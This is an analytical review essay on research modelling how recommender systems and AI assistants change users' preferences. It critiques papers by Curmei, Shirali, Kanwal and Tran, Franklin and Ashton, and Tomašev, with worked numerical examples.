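Researchers have combined the disciplines far more often in theory than in experiments. They have built ideas from psychology, economics and philosophy into mathematical models of how people and AI systems influence each other, but have hardly tested those models on people. Kirk and colleagues came closer to the research called for in 2022 with a month-long trial in which they varied a chatbot's warmth. They used machine learning to build the chatbots and psychology to measure liking and wanting separately.

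### Psychological mechanisms in recommender models

Simulating a recommender's users requires a rule for how their tastes change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking these rules from experimental psychology. Researchers would write a documented psychological effect as an equation, simulate it to see what it predicts, and compare the predictions with data from a real recommender.

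One of their effects is mere exposure. A list of numbers π describes a user's tastes, another list v describes the item she sees, and seeing it changes her tastes by

π(t+1) − π(t) = γ(v(t) − π(t))

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each viewing moves her towards the item. Suppose a viewer's tastes consist of two numbers, 0 for woodworking and 1 for football, and that a woodworking video scores 1 and 0. With γ at 0.1, a value that Curmei and colleagues use in their simulations, one video moves her to 0.1 and 0.9. Ten videos move her to about 0.65 and 0.35.

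Curmei and colleagues criticise a rival model for its implausible prediction of unlimited interest. In their own equation, a viewer's liking for woodworking can't grow without limit, because each increase is smaller than the last. However, the equation also makes her lose interest in football every time she watches woodworking. The classic experiments don't imply that watching one thing makes people lose interest in everything else.

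The value of γ is also a guess. In one experiment the paper cites, people rated the shapes of invented products 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for each extra viewing. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points. If presentation can change the effect that much, a single γ for a whole feed is unlikely to be right.

Curmei and colleagues also model operant conditioning, in which tastes move towards content that turns out better than expected and away from content that turns out worse. Psychologists developed the idea to explain behaviour, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to preferences takes an extra assumption. Their third effect is hedonic adaptation, in which enjoyment returns to a personal baseline. Some of the evidence for it covers very short periods. In one study, people's enjoyment of a song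 fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, but someone can tire of a song within a minute and still want to hear it tomorrow.

The equations make testable predictions, which the causal diagram in the 2022 call hardly did. They predict that a user's ratings stay fairly steady under mere exposure, even as the content changes, but swing under operant conditioning. In the second case, her interest in a subject grows until her expectations catch up, then collapses after a slight disappointment, and eventually she takes up something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no such swings in the psychological literature, so their operant conditioning equation may be wrong. They didn't compare the predictions with real data, which is the last step of their own method.

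They also simulated a recommender that keeps pushing users' tastes in whichever direction they last moved. It did worse than a standard recommender when simulated users had fixed tastes, but better on both engagement and the variety of what they consumed when mere exposure changed their tastes. A company that tracked only those two measures would choose the recommender that pushed its users' tastes.

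### Users who push back

The users in those simulations accept whatever the feed does to them, but real people sometimes skip a video they would enjoy so that the app won't show them more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead someone has to think for this to be worthwhile. Shirali combines the distinction in psychology between an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2" with the Stackelberg game from economics, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

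In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side decides whether to play what the music service recommends, while her impulsive side decides how long she listens, which is longer for the singer. Because the service maximises listening time, it will keep offering the singer if she always presses play. She can teach it not to by refusing to play the singer, but then she gets nothing from that recommendation.

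Suppose (with invented numbers) that calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer 4. A refusal costs her 4 once and gains her 1 at every later step, so she breaks even after four more recommendations. She therefore has to look more than five steps ahead in total. In general, refusing pays only if

horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the content she would choose on reflection and r(a) is the value of the tempting content. If the singer were worth 4.9, she would have to look more than 50 steps ahead. The formula applies when the service's other users mostly do want the singer. If enough people share her interests and would refuse the singer, the service offers calm music from the start.

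A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering easier, because she can tell the service what she wants without giving up the song. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of pressing the button counts as 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. This is an argument for controls such as "see less like this". A platform could test it by giving the button to a random half of its users.

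A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead plays the singer every time. Shirali describes her as aligned with the algorithm's objective, but the model holds her interests fixed throughout a session, so only her behaviour changes. The model also assumes she knows what each kind of music is worth to her. Della Lena and colleagues showed why a recommender's users may not know this, and a listener who overrates the singer's songs has no reason to refuse them. Shirali's results are mathematical proofs, but the paper cites other researchers' evidence that people behave strategically towards recommenders.

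### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran draw on more disciplines than either of those papers. They use psychology, economics and sociology to argue that preferences have layers. They also use control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system, to say what an AI system may do to those preferences. They call this approach Constructive Alignment.

They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. The woman with the woodworking videos may want another clip now, aim to build a bookcase, think of herself as someone who makes things, and value self-reliance. The layers can conflict. For example, an evening of clips satisfies the want but leaves the bookcase unbuilt.

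At each moment t, the model contains the state of the world x, the person's layered preferences θ and her beliefs b. The AI system takes an action a within an interaction structure m, which covers how it presents information and frames options. Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(x, θ, b) at t+1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at t)

Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDP puts beliefs, moods and wants into a single variable, so giving beliefs their own variable is an improvement. But the separation is incomplete because instrumental goals depend on beliefs. When the toothpaste buyer changes her mind about fluoride, both the belief variable b and θ change.

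The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints.

- Inner coherence: the total conflict between her layers of preference must stay below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not depart too far from the course they would have taken under a baseline.
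- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not, on average, grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences and credit the term to the 2022 call. In the call, a meta-preference was the person's own, but Kanwal and Tran use the term for a limit on the system, which designers could set without asking the person. Someone who wanted an app to change her a lot, like the author who wished he liked mushrooms, would need a way to raise her own limit. Reflective endorsement takes account of her opinion, but only at the end, after the system has influenced her.

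Bounded influence is the constraint closest to the subject of the call. At each step, it compares the preferences expected with the system to those expected under the baseline:

gap(t) = d(expected θ(t) with the system, expected θ(t) under the baseline)

where d is some measure of distance. The system must then satisfy two conditions:

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is the influence budget for the whole period, and δ is a cap that applies at each step.

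In a made-up case, a woman's liking for woodworking would stay at 3 out of 10 without an app. With the app, it rises by half a point a month for three months and then levels off. The designers have set B at 5 and δ at 2.

| Month | Liking with the app | Liking without it | Gap | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
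| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The app exceeds its budget in month 5, although her liking hasn't moved since month 3, because the sum counts a change again in every month that it lasts. A small permanent change will therefore exhaust any budget eventually, while a big change that fades quickly may use very little of it. That could be a sensible way to count influence, since lasting changes matter more, but a designer who expects B to limit the amount of change would be wrong.

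Kanwal and Tran want the cap δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A jump of 1.9 points in one month would pass, while a drift of 0.1 points a month would fail after 21 months. They could limit speed by capping how much the distance grows from one month to the next.

Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss influence altogether. Suppose an app is equally likely to raise or lower her liking by 3 points. The average stays at the baseline, so the gap is zero, even though the app is certain to change her liking.

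Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and say openly what it leaves undecided:

- how to divide preferences into layers
- how to measure conflict between the layers, and dissatisfaction at the end
- which measure of distance d to use
- how large the limits, including B and δ, should be
- which baseline to use
- how to estimate errors in people's beliefs.

The choice of baseline could decide most cases. The paper suggests that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, who would also have changed the pupil. It concedes that no intervention is a poor baseline for somebody whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. It gives no formula for empowerment and reports no tests of the framework on people or in a simulation.

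### Are preferences the wrong target?

Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, who wrote the 2022 call with two others, later helped to write *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The paper raises a more basic doubt by arguing that developers shouldn't use a person's preferences as the target for a general-purpose AI system.

When someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI system can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. But when they change through drift or a new way of life, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the preferences alone don't determine which the system should serve.

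The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. It points out that developers already do something like this when they ask evaluators whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, harmless or true, since these questions are about how well the chatbot did its job rather than what the evaluators want for themselves. The paper still accepts learning from preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade off one consideration against another.

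The suggested standard for a general-purpose system is a good assistant. It admits that it is unsure what the person wants, and it helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It lets her values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's values, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

Role-based norms handle some cases that other approaches can't. A tutor's job includes getting pupils to enjoy mathematics, but a news feed has no such role in making readers enjoy their anger. Diana's trainer and Bob's recommender have different roles, even though Carroll and colleagues' model gave them the same numbers. The assistant that talked a woman out of her diet did its job badly, regardless of what she thought a month later.

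But many AI systems have no settled role. A feed is a little like both a newspaper editor and a shop window, and people would expect different things from each. A companion chatbot might count as a friend, an entertainer or a product. Companies will presumably favour whichever description gives them the fewest obligations.

A defender of Preference Science could also reply that the good-assistant standard depends on the research it seems to replace. The standard forbids manipulating people's values but allows those values to grow. To check whether an assistant has complied, someone has to establish whether a user's values changed, whether the assistant caused the change, and whether it did so in an acceptable way. The paper itself says that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes. The people who negotiate the standards will also have preferences about them, which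 AI systems may have influenced by then.

Supporters of role-based norms have a partial answer, because many professional rules govern conduct and don't require proof of an effect. A therapist who starts a romance with a client breaks the rules even if the client is no worse off. A rule that forbids an AI assistant from hiding sponsorship, or from arguing against a goal it has agreed to support, would work the same way. A regulator could enforce it without measuring anyone's preferences.

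That seems right about enforcement, but the people who write such rules still need to know which kinds of conduct change what users want. If a month with a warm chatbot makes people want AI companionship more, that matters for deciding how warm a good assistant should be, and it took an experiment to find out. Role-based norms give developers a better target than preferences do, but most of the research programme is still needed.

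### From one person to a society

Most of this work considers one user at a time. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 position paper by Hua Shen and colleagues, takes a broader view, in which developers fit AI systems to people while people and societies adjust to those systems. Kanwal and Tran group it with other research on mutual adaptation, which they find largely descriptive. Some of that research documents changes in people's self-confidence or in how they communicate, rather than in what they want.

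Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, turn the idea into equations. The authors work at Google DeepMind, and they build on Constructive Alignment and on older models of how opinions spread through social networks. In their model, everybody has a personal AI assistant. Each person has values V, her assistant has an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. At every step, her values move

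- towards M, at a rate α that represents the assistant's influence
- towards E, at a rate w, as she learns what works
- towards the average of her neighbours' values
- slightly at random.

Meanwhile, M moves towards V at rate λ. Because the assistant builds M from her past, the assistant's influence pulls her back towards what she used to value.

If conditions change at a constant speed, and one ignores her neighbours and the random movement, she ends up behind them by

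(α + λ) / (λw) steps

With the settings Tomašev and colleagues normally use (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updated its estimate five times as fast, she would be 24 steps behind, which means that out-of-date assistants cause much of the harm in the model. She may not notice, because people in the model rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

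The lag can spread to institutions. Suppose E also follows what people value on average, as laws tend to follow public opinion, and does so at the same rate w. With the settings above, society then changes at a third of the speed that outside conditions alone would produce, compared with half if nobody had an assistant.

These conclusions depend heavily on how the model defines its terms. In the model, people do well when their values are close to E, so keeping old values always makes them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that kept its user close to her old values might be good for her. They also call α "alignment strength", while admitting that this isn't the usual meaning. Their finding that stronger alignment makes people worse off is about the influence of an assistant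 that is always somewhat out of date.

The paper also describes groups losing their distinct values. If one group does best at +1 and another at −1, strong enough social ties pull both to 0, which suits neither. The assistants don't affect this result, because conditions are fixed and each assistant's estimate eventually matches its user. But in an extension of the model, developers build the same values into all the assistants, and everyone moves towards those values even without strong social ties.

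In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, all three companies' chatbots moved people's answers in the same direction. This is a small hint that chatbots pull people in a common direction rather than towards each person's own past. But these chatbots had not interacted with their users before, so they had no past to pull anyone towards.

### Signs of an organised field

A field usually needs some agreement on what to measure, and these models don't share a measure.

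| Work | Fields combined | What represents a preference | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curmei and colleagues | Psychology, recommender systems | A list of numbers for tastes | Simulations |
| Shirali | Psychology, economics, machine learning | The value of each kind of content, which never changes | Proofs |
| Kanwal and Tran | Psychology, economics, sociology, control theory | Four layers, in a form left open | A framework only |
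| Tomašev and colleagues | Opinion dynamics, cultural evolution, AI alignment | Usually 60 numbers for values | Proofs and simulations |

The experiments on people have the same problem, so it would be hard to pool their results or use them to set the parameters of any of these models.

The call has had some influence. Kanwal and Tran, who weren't involved in it, took the idea of meta-preferences from it and presented their paper at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026 with a foundation's support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, and a paper by Tomašev and colleagues also cite the call, but both share authors with it. Researchers now work on similar questions under several names, including socioaffective, constructive and bidirectional alignment. Bidirectional alignment had its own workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025.

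The criticism of preferences as a target also appears in writing for a wider audience. A research brief from an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) cites it when describing the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

The wider study of AI alignment still mostly doesn't combine the disciplines. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* analysed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. It concludes that alignment researchers seldom consult the disciplines that have long studied values. The 94 papers are about values in general, so the analysis isn't a direct measure of research on preference change, but it suggests that the work in the table is unusual.

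Researchers who have tried to combine the disciplines report practical obstacles. Kanwal and Tran note that a system can't observe preferences or beliefs and has to infer both from what people do and say. They also want benchmarks for long-term effects on people; developers now mostly measure short-term satisfaction. Curmei and colleagues had to work with mere-exposure research that often uses meaningless stimuli and so offers little evidence about feeds. Tomašev and colleagues kept their model simple partly because simulating a large population with language models takes so much computing.

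Some of the missing work looks feasible. The swings that Curmei and colleagues predict would show up in a platform's records of its recommendations and users' ratings, and researchers in the EU can now apply for such data from the largest platforms. The absence of these swings would count against one of the equations. If they did appear, researchers would still have to find out whether users' tastes had risen and fallen or only their ratings.
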